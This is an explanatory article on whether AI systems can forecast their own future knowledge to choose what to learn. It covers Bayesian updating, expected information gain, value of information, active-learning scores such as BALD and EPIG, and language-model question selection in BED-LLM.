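# Can an AI system simulate its own future knowledge to plan what to learn?

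## What it means to simulate a future state of knowledge

A machine-learning system improves by learning from data, which people usually choose. The system could also choose its own data, by predicting what it would know after seeing each available item and picking the most promising one. Statisticians study the problem of choosing data as the design of experiments. Machine-learning researchers study it as active learning, in which the learner picks which examples people label, and as curriculum learning, in which training tasks are selected and ordered. A good forecast of what the system would learn would help with all of these. Such a forecast is a simulation of a state of knowledge that the system has not yet reached.

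Suppose a chemist can choose from thousands of combinations of ligand, solvent and temperature but has money for only fifty reactions. The chemist asks a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, to choose which ones to run. For each candidate reaction, the model should consider the possible results and how each would change its predictions for all the untested reactions. A hospital with one radiologist to label scans has the same problem, as does a company that can license only some of the documents on offer.

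In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading language models propose batches of experiments on seven datasets, ranging from protein engineering to catalysis. A lookup table supplied the results in place of a laboratory, and each batch's results went into the prompt before the model proposed the next batch. No model beat the average statistical method overall. Prior chemical knowledge helped inconsistently. Its estimated benefit was equivalent to about one extra batch of data, with an uncertainty range that included no benefit.

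### Where a system keeps what it knows

A system's knowledge state is whatever its answers depend on at a given moment. It can consist of explicit probabilities, a network's weights, or text. An update is the change that new data cause in that state.

The clearest case is knowledge written as explicit probabilities, which is called a belief state. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) describes an agent that starts with a probability for every environment it might be in. When it observes something, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each environment by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescaling so that the total is one. A computer can do the same calculation for an imagined observation, so simulating future knowledge is well defined here.

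A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on examples. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error, making actions more likely when they have earned a reward. Each method changes many weights, none of which is labelled with a hypothesis, so someone has to test the network to find out what the changes did. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) does this by tracking the loss on a chosen test example from one training step to the next.

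The third form is text in the model's context: the prompt, the conversation so far, the documents it has opened, and any notes it has saved and read back. Reading does not change the weights, so the update consists of the added text and its effect on later answers, which can be large. In tests by Akke and colleagues, 92% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned exploring, yet the models kept choosing candidates close to those already listed in the prompt. When the experimenters removed the list of past results, the models explored again.

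Many systems combine these forms. In one version of the same experiment, the language model had its weights, a prompt full of results, and a tool that returned explicit statistical estimates for every candidate. Anyone forecasting what such a system "will know" has to specify which of the three they mean.

### What a reasoner can foresee

Suppose a hypothesis has probability 0.30, and a test for it comes out positive 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Before running the test, a reasoner can work out how likely each result is and how it would change the probability of the hypothesis.

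A positive result occurs if the hypothesis is true and the test detects it (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27), or if the hypothesis is false and the test gives a false positive (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14). The chance of a positive result is therefore 0.41, and after one the hypothesis has probability 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. A negative result has a chance of 0.59 and lowers the probability to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. The average of these two future probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 = 0.30, which is the reasoner's starting probability.

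For any test, the average of the possible future beliefs, weighted by the reasoner's own probabilities for the results, equals the present belief. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the definition to any number of steps ahead, so the expected belief after ten more answers is the same as the belief now. Intuitively, a reasoner who expected, on average, to be more confident tomorrow would already have reason to be more confident today.

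The rule allows an update in one direction to be more likely than in the other, so the common summary that the direction is unpredictable is slightly too strong. In the example, belief has a 59% chance of falling by about 0.25 and a 41% chance of rising by about 0.36, so the expected change is zero.

The system can, however, predict how far a test will move its belief on average, and planning depends on that prediction. The test above will move belief by an average of 0.29, in one direction or the other. A weaker test that comes out positive 60% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 50% if it is false would leave belief at about 0.34 or 0.26, an average movement of 0.04. Expected future belief is the same for both tests, so only the spread of possible beliefs can help the system choose between them. The usual ways of scoring a question reward this spread, for instance by measuring the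 expected fall in uncertainty in bits.

### Whether language models keep to the rule

Bayes' rule guarantees all this for a belief state, but nothing guarantees it for a language model, so it has to be tested. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models of the time on data resembling coin flips and found that they roughly followed Bayes' rule over short runs but clearly broke it over longer ones. If that pattern persists, the first few steps of a model's simulated future deserve more trust than later ones.

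*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied how models reason in words about forecasting questions, contested value questions and the acceptance of academic papers. A second model read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the belief expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. For a rational reasoner, the slope should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, meaning that the higher the starting belief, the more it tended to rise, a pattern the researchers call entrenchment.

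Akke and colleagues found the reverse. Their models overreacted to incoming data on every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs, most of all after the first batch. They also found that measurement noise alone can make a perfect reasoner appear to overreact, because a measurement that puts the starting belief too high makes the following change look too low. They corrected for this and the overreaction remained. This noise cannot explain the earlier result either, since it pushes the slope in the opposite direction. A more likely explanation is that the experiments measured different things. He and colleagues mostly studied models reasoning about information they already had, while the chemistry models received new measurements at every turn.

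Neither result quite proves incoherence. A reasoner whose starting probabilities are too close to 50% will move away from 50% as evidence arrives, and an outside observer could predict this even if the reasoner applied Bayes' rule correctly. The distinction between incoherent updating and poor starting probabilities matters less for planning, because in either case a planner that assumed ideal updating would wrongly forecast no average drift in the model's beliefs, and a record of past updates could reveal the error.

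### Trusting a future self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, called the reflection principle. In the rough version given by Briggs in *Distorted Reflection*, an agent should treat its future selves as experts, so its current credence (degree of belief) in any proposition should equal its expected future credence. This is a stronger requirement than the arithmetic above because it applies to the beliefs the agent will actually have, however it comes by them, whereas the arithmetic applies to the beliefs a reasoner would reach by updating correctly on a test result.

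An agent should not adopt the opinions it expects to hold later if it also expects its judgement to be impaired. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that critics mostly relied on cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his judgement. Spohn (2023) adds that a future self may have forgotten things, or be tired, drugged or brainwashed. Van Fraassen's generalised principle requires only that a present opinion lie within the range of opinions the agent may come to hold. The test example meets this requirement, since 0.30 lies between 0.05 and 0.66, but the narrower requirement still does not make a future self with impaired judgement an expert.

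So the principle is a sound guide when the agent expects its information to improve. AI systems can fail to meet that condition, since fine-tuning on new material can damage old skills and a long task can push early notes out of a model's context. Simulating future knowledge is still useful in such cases, but as a way to guard against the change, as when Ulysses foresaw that his judgment would get worse and had his crew tie him to the mast.

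### What no forecast can contain

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1972) argues that if human knowledge really grows, nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow. This seems to rule out simulating a future state of knowledge altogether. The argument appears in a 1957 preface included in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish translation of *The Poverty of Historicism*. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what it would be and how it would work would already have discovered it.

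Popper concedes that this falls short of a logical proof. Elsewhere he claims to prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Attempts to do so succeed only after the event, too late to count as predictions. Popper extends the conclusion to societies of predictors. He develops the argument in *The Open Universe*. In the London Review of Books' review of the book, the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted the more modest claim that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

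Popper's argument rules out having the answer before doing the work. It doesn't apply to the 0.30 example, because the reasoner there never claims to know which result will come. The reasoner lists the possible results, gives each a probability, and works out what it would believe in each case. Popper allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and "if the test is positive, belief will be 0.66" has that form.

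A belief state covers only the hypotheses that someone put into it, which limits what a system can simulate learning. A chemist's model can simulate each reaction giving a high or a low yield, but it cannot assign a probability to a mechanism that nobody has thought of, so it cannot compute how learning of that mechanism would change its other beliefs. Simulated learning therefore works best for questions whose possible answers can be listed in advance. It will tend to undervalue open-ended exploration, where the best outcome may be an answer that nobody had listed.

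### Why every useful simulator leaves something out

Popper's predictor gets its answer only once the event is over, and predicting the result of training a network is difficult in much the same way. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and for networks in general, nobody knows how to jump exactly to the end. Guu and colleagues note that running the training always simulates it perfectly, but is too slow for comparing options. They want a simulator that takes seconds where training takes hours or days, and they accept that it will be less accurate.

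Choosing among items takes even more computation. Suppose a system must choose one image out of a thousand to label, and each image could belong to any of ten classes. Because the labels are not yet known, an exact comparison would require training once for every image with every possible label, which is ten thousand training runs to pick one example. Reading poses a similar problem. The surest way to find out what a language model would know after reading a document it already has is to have it read the document. If the document isn't available, the model must first predict its contents, and the prediction may be wrong.

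A system that represents its knowledge as explicit probabilities, called a belief state, can sometimes calculate part of its future knowledge in advance. In a Gaussian process, a statistical model common in experiment planning, the uncertainty left after a measurement depends on where the measurement is taken and not on its result, provided the model's settings stay fixed. The system can therefore calculate that uncertainty exactly before measuring, with little computation. But planning over many steps takes a lot of computation even with explicit probabilities. With twenty repeatable tests and two possible results for each, a five-step plan has 40⁵ possible histories, or about 102 million. Sorg and colleagues call full Bayesian planning intractable in general because the set of possible belief states is often huge or infinite, and an agent that keeps learning may never visit the same one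 twice.

A common shortcut is to average over the agent's current beliefs and plan as though that average were the true world. The agent still learns from each real action, but its beliefs stay fixed within the plan, so the plan assigns no value to an action that is useful only for what it would teach. One remedy is to add a bonus for actions whose effects the agent is unsure about. Many simulators of neural network training use a different shortcut. They add up the separate effects of training examples, which misses the fact that the second of two near-identical examples teaches little. Either shortcut matters only if including what it omits would change which action or training example is chosen.

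A system that plans its own learning has to get through five steps, and it can go wrong at any of them:

1. Estimate present knowledge. The chemist's model needs to know which yields it can already predict, and how reliably.
2. Predict the update. For each candidate reaction, it works out the possible results and the knowledge state that would follow each one.
3. Score the result. A large change in belief may be worth little if it concerns reactions the chemist will never use.
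4. Plan a sequence. Two reactions that look valuable separately may teach the same thing, while a dull one may make the next far more informative.
5. Collect and correct. The model obtains the real result, compares what it learned with what it expected to learn, and revises both its plan and its way of forecasting.

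## Scoring information before it is collected

Once a system has predicted how each possible answer would change its knowledge, it has to score each question so it can choose one. Expected information gain measures how much uncertainty the answer should remove, while value of information measures how much the answer should improve a later decision. The two measures often lead to the same choice, but a learner that relies on the wrong one can use all its questions to learn facts it will never need.

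### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a belief that gives each hypothesis a probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely suspects have 3 bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will find the culprit. Certainty has an entropy of zero.

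In the earlier example, where a hypothesis has probability 0.30, the entropy is 0.88 bits. A negative test result would lower the probability to 0.05 and the entropy to 0.29 bits. A positive result would raise the entropy to 0.93 bits, because 0.66 is closer to an even chance than 0.30 is. The reasoner would then be better informed and also less certain than before. Weighted by the chance of each result, the entropy after the test is 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.29 = 0.55 bits, so the test should remove 0.33 bits on average. This average is the expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a way to compare experiments:

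expected information gain = H(belief now) − Σ P(answer) × H(belief after that answer)

A single answer can increase uncertainty, but if the reasoner updates by Bayes' rule, its expected uncertainty after the answer is never higher than its current uncertainty. The weaker test from the earlier example is expected to reduce uncertainty by only 0.006 bits.

The same number can be computed from the other direction, by asking how much the truth would reveal about the answer:

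expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the truth were known)

In the example, the test result has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true would still have 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the result, because the test makes errors. The difference is again 0.33 bits. Calculating the gain this way is much more practical for machine learning, because a network has too many possible states of knowledge to enumerate, while the possible answers may be just "yes" and "no". It also shows why an unpredictable answer can be uninformative. The result of a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing whether an unrelated hypothesis is true would not reduce it, so the expected gain is zero.

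The example assumed the test's error rates, but a real system has to estimate them, often from records that someone else collected for another purpose. *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that decides which measurement to take next, such as a blood test or a scan. Hospitals order scans mainly for patients whose earlier tests were worrying, so the records show what scans reveal about those patients and little about anyone else. The paper proves that the expected gain can still be estimated from such records under three conditions: the recorded facts explain which measurements are missing, taking a measurement does not itself change the outcome, and every measurement was sometimes taken in every situation. If a hospital never scans young patients, the last condition fails, and its records cannot be used to estimate what their scans would have shown.

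### When fewer bits are worth more

Suppose the reasoner must now guess whether the hypothesis is true and gains one point for being right. Without the test, the best guess is "false", which is right with probability 0.70. With the test, the reasoner guesses "true" after a positive result and "false" after a negative one, and is right with probability 0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83. The value of information is therefore 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13 points.

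Two other tests of the same hypothesis show how the scores can diverge. A screening test never misses a true hypothesis but comes out positive half the time when the hypothesis is false. A confirming test misses 40% of true hypotheses but rarely gives a false alarm.

| Test | Positive if true | Positive if false | Expected information gain | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.70 |
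| Original | 90% | 20% | 0.33 bits | 0.83 |
| Screening | 100% | 50% | 0.23 bits | 0.70 |
| Confirming | 60% | 10% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 |

The screening test removes more uncertainty than the confirming test, but it has no value here. Even after a positive result, the hypothesis has a probability of only 0.46, so the reasoner guesses "false" whatever the result. A test is useful for a decision only if at least one of its possible results would change that decision.

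The ranking also depends on the stakes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a patient has a dangerous infection, and that failing to treat it does ten times as much harm as treating a healthy patient. With no test, the doctor should treat everyone, for an expected harm of 0.70. The screening test halves this to 0.35, because the doctor can safely send home a patient who tests negative. The confirming test now does not reduce it at all, because a negative result leaves a 16% chance of infection and the doctor would treat the patient anyway. The expected information gain of each test is unchanged.

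Entropy therefore stands in for a decision that nobody has specified. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this connection exact in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*. Any rule for penalising bad decisions defines its own measure of uncertainty, which is the expected penalty after making the best available choice. For right-or-wrong guesses, this is the chance of error. For a forecaster who states a probability and is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, it is entropy. Expected information gain is thus the value of information for a forecaster scored in this way. This makes it a reasonable default when a system doesn't yet know how it will use what it learns, but a poor choice when it does.

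### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, such as the points in the guessing game.) The proof is short. The reasoner could always ignore the answer and do whatever it would have done anyway, which gives the same expected utility as not asking. Choosing the best action separately for each answer can only equal or improve on that:

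Σ P(answer) × best expected utility given that answer ≥ best expected utility without asking

The two sides are equal when no answer would change the choice, as with the screening test in the guessing game. Otherwise the left side is larger.

The theorem requires that getting the information takes no money, time or attention. The reasoner must be able to list the possible answers in advance, update by Bayes' rule on the one it gets, and then take the action with the highest expected utility. Asking the question must not change which actions are available or the utility of their outcomes.

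The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case in 1971 where insurance breaks that last condition. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of an illness that would cost 100, and can insure against it for a fair premium of 30. Someone offers a free test, with the error rates of the original example, whose result the insurer will also see. After the test, the fair premium will be either 66 or 5, depending on the result. The expected premium is still 30, but a person who dislikes risk would rather pay 30 for certain. The person should refuse the test because it would remove the option of insuring against its result.

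More information can hurt a learner that updates badly, even without an insurer. The weak test comes out positive 60% of the time for a true hypothesis and 50% of the time for a false one. An ideal reasoner keeps guessing "false" whatever the result and is right 70% of the time. A reasoner that overreacts, guessing "true" after every positive result, is right only 53% of the time. Akke and colleagues found that language models overreacted to new chemistry data, so Good's guarantee may not hold when the learner is a language model.

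The theorem also doesn't show which data a learner with a fixed budget should buy. Even an ideal reasoner that buys fifty labels gives up fifty others, and if it chooses using a poor score, it might have learned more from fifty labels picked at random.

### Scores for neural networks

A network has no list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, so researchers have to approximate. They usually give the learner a pool of unlabelled examples, score each one, have people label the highest-scoring ones, retrain the learner, and repeat.

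Uncertainty sampling is the oldest and cheapest score in common use. In the version that Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, describe as perhaps the most widely used, the learner picks the example x whose label has the highest entropy under its current predictions:

score(x) = −Σ P(label | x) log₂ P(label | x)

This simulates only the answer, not how training on that answer would change the network. It keeps the entropy of the answer from the formula for expected information gain but drops the correction for noise, so it gives a high score to a photograph too blurred for anyone to label.

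BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, puts the correction back. It needs several plausible versions of the network. One way to get them is to train a group of networks separately. Another is to run a single network many times while randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called dropout. The score is

BALD(x) = H(average prediction for x) − average H(each version's prediction for x)

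Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs. For one photograph, every version of the network gives "cat" a probability of 50%. For another, half the versions give 95% and half give 5%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so uncertainty sampling gives each photograph 1 bit. BALD gives the first photograph zero and the second 0.71 bits, because a label for the second would show which versions were wrong. In effect, BALD simulates reweighting the versions after each possible label. This requires only arithmetic on current predictions, whereas an exact comparison would require thousands of training runs.

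This shortcut assumes that training reweights a fixed set of networks by Bayes' rule. Real training doesn't work this way, so a label that would settle the disagreement in theory may not settle it in practice.

BALD also ignores which predictions the network will be used for. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. Suppose a statistical model has to learn an unknown curve, but only the curve's values between 0 and 1 matter. The curve is measured at points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information gained about the part that matters goes to zero. In a simple two-class problem from the same paper, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool of examples to choose from grew, and with 100,000 examples it did far worse than picking at random. A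 bigger pool contains more highly unusual examples, which get the highest scores.

Their alternative is called EPIG, for expected predictive information gain. It starts with a sample of the inputs on which the network will have to make predictions, called target inputs. For each candidate x, it works out how much the label of x would be expected to reveal about the label of a target input, then averages over the sample:

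EPIG(x) = average over target inputs of [H(target's label) − expected H(target's label after seeing the label of x)]

EPIG thus simulates how much particular future predictions would improve, whereas BALD simulates how much the set of possible networks would narrow in general. EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification problems because it pairs each candidate with many targets. In tests on telescope, satellite and speech data, it matched or beat BALD. Its lead over BALD was largest on a task that involved only handwritten 1s and 7s, although the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still did well on that task when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, so a learner with only a rough idea of its future task can use it.

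EPIG counts all uncertainty about the targets equally, regardless of how much an error would matter. Like BALD, it assumes that training will update the model as Bayes' rule would. Both methods usually score one label at a time, so they leave out what a label would make possible later, which the next section covers.

### Letting a language model choose its questions

Large language models make it possible again to work from something close to a list of hypotheses, because they can write one. In *BED-LLM* (BED stands for Bayesian experimental design), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use this to choose questions by expected information gain. They tested the method mainly on 20 Questions, where one model has to identify an animal, celebrity or thing given only to another model.

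At each turn, the system asks the language model for a varied list of candidates, such as famous people, that fit the answers so far. It then has the model check each candidate against every earlier answer and removes those that don't fit. It gives the remaining candidates equal probability. Next, the model proposes several questions. For each question and remaining candidate, the model gives the probability of a "yes", and the system computes the expected information gain from these probabilities. It asks the question with the highest score, records the answer, and starts again.

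In the researchers' illustration, the answer to whether the person is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person's identity were known, so the question's gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a similar entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of that would remain even with the identity known. A system that scored questions only by the entropy of their answers would rate the two about equally.

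BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for a good question, across the set-ups the researchers tried. They also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won the following percentages of games.

| How the system chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the model for a good question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
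| Highest answer entropy, no noise correction | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Imagined each answer, then asked the model what it would believe | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Expected information gain, candidates not checked | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Each figure comes from 100 games, with a standard error of up to five points. The third row is the most literal attempt at simulating future knowledge. It adds an imaginary answer to the prompt and measures the model's updated probabilities. This did much worse than listing hypotheses and predicting the answer under each one. The researchers' explanation is that a model's probabilities are more reliable for a simple "yes" or "no" than for a huge range of possible animals or people.

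The fourth row matters more for anyone hoping to plan with a language model's own beliefs. When the system skipped the check against earlier answers, the model kept suggesting candidates that those answers had ruled out. With these wrong beliefs, choosing questions by expected information gain did worse on animals and things than relying on the model's unaided judgement.

BED-LLM also helped, though less, when the hidden target was a person's taste in films. The system could ask five questions before recommending ten films, and another model, playing the user, rated the recommendations. Without the noise correction, choosing questions by answer entropy alone gave no improvement over plain prompting. Answer entropy can favour a question about favourite ice cream, whose answer is very unpredictable but reveals nothing about films.

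A later test was less favourable. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of BED-LLM on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. On the larger model, BED-LLM beat their own method on plants but did much worse than the unaided model on animals. Size alone is unlikely to explain this, since BED-LLM raised success on animals from 8% to 63% when Choudhury and colleagues tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. The two groups also counted success differently. Choudhury and colleagues checked the system's best guess after every turn without counting it as a question, whereas Hartmann and colleagues required the system to name the answer within its twenty questions. The method may also be sensitive to implementation details.

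The method is slow because the system has to generate and check candidates at every turn. In the 2026 tests, a game took 25 to 36 times as long as with the unaided model. Hartmann and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding both correct guesses and questions with a high expected information gain. The trained model asks its questions without generating and checking candidates during the game. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, but raised the larger model's by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. On a medical question-asking test that neither model had trained on, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger model's barely changed. The researchers have not yet separated the effects of the two rewards, so some of the improvement may come from learning to guess sooner. The smaller model did start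 making specific guesses earlier in the game.

### Does it beat choosing at random?

Random choice takes no extra work and gives a fair sample of the pool, so it is the standard for judging any score. Older studies often reported that active learning greatly reduced the number of labels needed, by as much as a factor of ten on tasks such as sorting documents by topic and recognising objects.

Lowell and colleagues checked how dependable such savings were. They tried three kinds of model on four text-classification datasets, using uncertainty sampling, BALD and a method based on disagreement within a committee of models. For 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one method beat random choice. But someone running a real project has to pick a method in advance, and an individual method beat random choice only 60.9% of the time. The differences were mostly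 small. With a tenth of the pool labelled, using uncertainty sampling instead of random choice raised one network's accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences from 85.3% to 86.3%, but lowered another network's accuracy at sorting questions by subject from 65.2% to 63.8%. Results were more consistent for finding names of people and places in text, with typical gains of half a point to two points.

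A project also cannot easily find out which active learning method suits it. Comparing a method with random choice requires a good-sized random sample of labelled data, and projects use active learning to avoid the expense of labelling one.

Those experiments predate today's language models, which start any new task with a great deal of knowledge. Two recent studies tested active selection on such models and reached different conclusions.

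Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, had a strong "teacher" model write practice problems for "student" models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the student attempted a set of mathematics or logic problems, the researchers used a score to select 1,000 of them, and the teacher wrote a new problem and solution modelled on each. The researchers then retrained the student from its starting point on everything the teacher had written so far. For the same number of teacher-written problems, students taught this way did better than students trained on a single large set written in advance. Simple uncertainty sampling, which selects problems where the student assigned low probability to its own answers, was among the best scoring methods. It did at least as well as having the teacher grade the student's work,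 which takes far more computation, and better than scoring problems by the student's loss on the correct answers.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied preference training, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred reply more likely. Their active learner chose the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then the pairs of replies that differed most by the model's own estimate. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did seem to prevent some large drops in general ability. When the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, using one of the judges, random selection cut its score on general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks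 by almost 10 points on average, with very large variation between runs, while active selection left the score unchanged. The more robust models showed much smaller differences.

The two results are compatible. Kessler and colleagues' students were learning to solve problems they often got wrong, so it mattered which problems they practised. Oh and colleagues suggest that preference training mostly adjusts the style of a model that already has the relevant knowledge, in which case almost any pair of the model's own replies will work. They also tested only one selection rule, a popular shortcut that doesn't estimate information gain, so their result is stronger evidence against that shortcut than against simulating what each pair would teach.

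The studies also differ in the resources they require. Value of information leaves out the effort of getting the answer, and computing a score takes time too. If a radiologist must label every scan, even a modest saving in labels is worth a few extra minutes of computing per batch. But if another AI model supplies the labels in a second, labeling more examples at random is usually more efficient.

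### Questions that are hard but teach nothing

A high score can also mean that a question is beyond the learner. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about photographs. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Starting with more labelled data didn't help, nor did methods designed to pick a varied batch.

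To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each example's correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples in one dataset, that probability started and stayed low. These examples were labelled correctly, but many required reading text in the picture, such as the first word painted on a black car, which models of the time could not do. Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's bonnet. In another dataset, some questions had several correct answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many objects. The researchers call such groups collective outliers.

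Active learning picked large numbers of these examples early and moved on to easier ones only as they ran low. Random choice picked them only as often as they occurred in the pool. Uncertainty sampling fails here because the model stays unsure of the answer however many such examples it sees. BALD is also vulnerable, because its noise correction removes only questions that every plausible version of the network finds equally uncertain. Here the versions disagreed, and BALD's score treats disagreement as something a label will resolve. But a network that cannot read will not learn to read from the label "taxi". The score measured the answer's unpredictability well enough, but its calculation assumed that the network would learn from the label.

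When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This confirms that outliers were the problem but doesn't solve it, because the researchers identified them by training on the labels that active learning is meant to avoid collecting. To remove outliers before labeling, a learner would have to predict which examples it can learn from, and none of the scores above is designed to do that.

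### Data that outlive the model

A labelled dataset often stays in use long after its first model is obsolete. When a learner picks its own training examples, the resulting dataset suits that kind of model and may be less useful to another kind. Burr Settles raised this problem in a 2009 survey, which *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites. The learner chose examples to fill gaps in its own knowledge, and a later model may have different gaps. The chosen examples are also unrepresentative of the pool, a statistical problem that a later section covers.

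Lowell and colleagues measured the effect by using one model to select data and then training another on it. In text classification, the second model did better with the selected data than with random data in only 37.5% of cases. For example, an LSTM, a type of neural network, reached 67.2% accuracy on movie reviews after training on a random fifth of the pool, but only 65.1% when the reviews were selected using a support vector machine, an older kind of model. In the name-finding task, however, selected data generally helped the second model too.

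Data chosen by one model is more likely to suit another when the two are similar. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) examined models that use the transformer design, as today's language models do, and had already trained on large amounts of text. Using one model's chosen data to train another was generally reasonable, and how well it worked was linked to how similar the two models' own choices would have been. This suggests that a company or hospital paying for labels could protect itself cheaply by having two or three different models score the pool and giving priority to examples that all of them rate highly. If the models disagree about almost everything, a random sample is safer for a dataset that has to serve future models.

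## Planning several questions ahead

The scores described so far mostly rate one question at a time. A greedy learner always picks the question with the best immediate score and ignores what that question would make possible later. Often this hardly matters, but sometimes it leads the learner to use every question on the wrong things.

### A question that is useless on its own

Two hidden bits, A and B, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A system can ask two questions to learn the target. It can ask for A, for B, or for a hint about the target that is right 60% of the time.

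Suppose it asks for A and the answer is 1. The target is now 1 if B is 0 and 0 if B is 1. Both values of B are still equally likely, so the answer gave 0 bits of information about the target. Asking only for B would also give 0 bits, but the two answers together determine the target, a gain of 1 bit.

| Questions asked | Information about the target | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% |
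| A alone, or B alone | 0 bits | 50% |
| Hint alone | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| Hint and one of the two bits | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| A and B | 1 bit | 100% |

A greedy system compares 0, 0 and 0.03, and chooses the hint. Its one remaining question can't help, because one bit without the other still reveals nothing about the target, so it never learns the target. Scoring by value of information leads to the same mistake, since the hint raises the chance of a right guess and A alone does not.

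The trap depends on what the score measures. If the system scored questions by what they reveal about the pair of bits, asking for A would immediately score 1 bit and the hint would still score only 0.03, so greedy choice would ask for A and then B. Scores aimed at the predictions that matter, such as EPIG, keep a learner from collecting irrelevant facts, but they assign no value to a question whose only use is to prepare for another one.

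Greedy choice can also fail because an early choice limits the later ones. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cutting a line in two places so that the three pieces are as equal as possible. The best single cut is in the middle. After that, the best second cut is at one quarter or three quarters, which leaves one piece twice as long as the others. Someone who planned both cuts together would make them at one third and two thirds.

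### When greedy choice is nearly as good as planning

There is a large class of problems where greedy choice is provably close to the best. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, use the example of placing sensors to monitor an area. Adding a sensor helps a lot when there are few and less when there are many, since its range overlaps with theirs. Mathematicians call a score with such diminishing returns submodular. For any set of items S, any larger set T that contains it, and any item e outside both,

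f(S with e) − f(S) ≥ f(T with e) − f(T)

If adding an item also never lowers the score, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the same number of items. (The e in that fraction is the constant 2.718.)

That theorem covers choosing a fixed set in advance. A learner usually sees each answer before choosing its next question, so its plan is a policy, a rule that gives the next question for every possible run of answers. Golovin and Krause extend the theorem to policies. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of an item, given the observations so far, never rises as more observations come in. In the sensor example, some sensors may fail, and whoever is placing them learns whether each one works before placing the next. The 63% guarantee still holds for adaptive submodular problems. Under standard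 assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can guarantee more for all of them.

The condition also saves computation. Because an item's benefit can only fall, its new score can't exceed its old one. A system can therefore rescore the item with the highest old score and, if its new score is still higher than every other item's old score, choose it without rescoring the rest.

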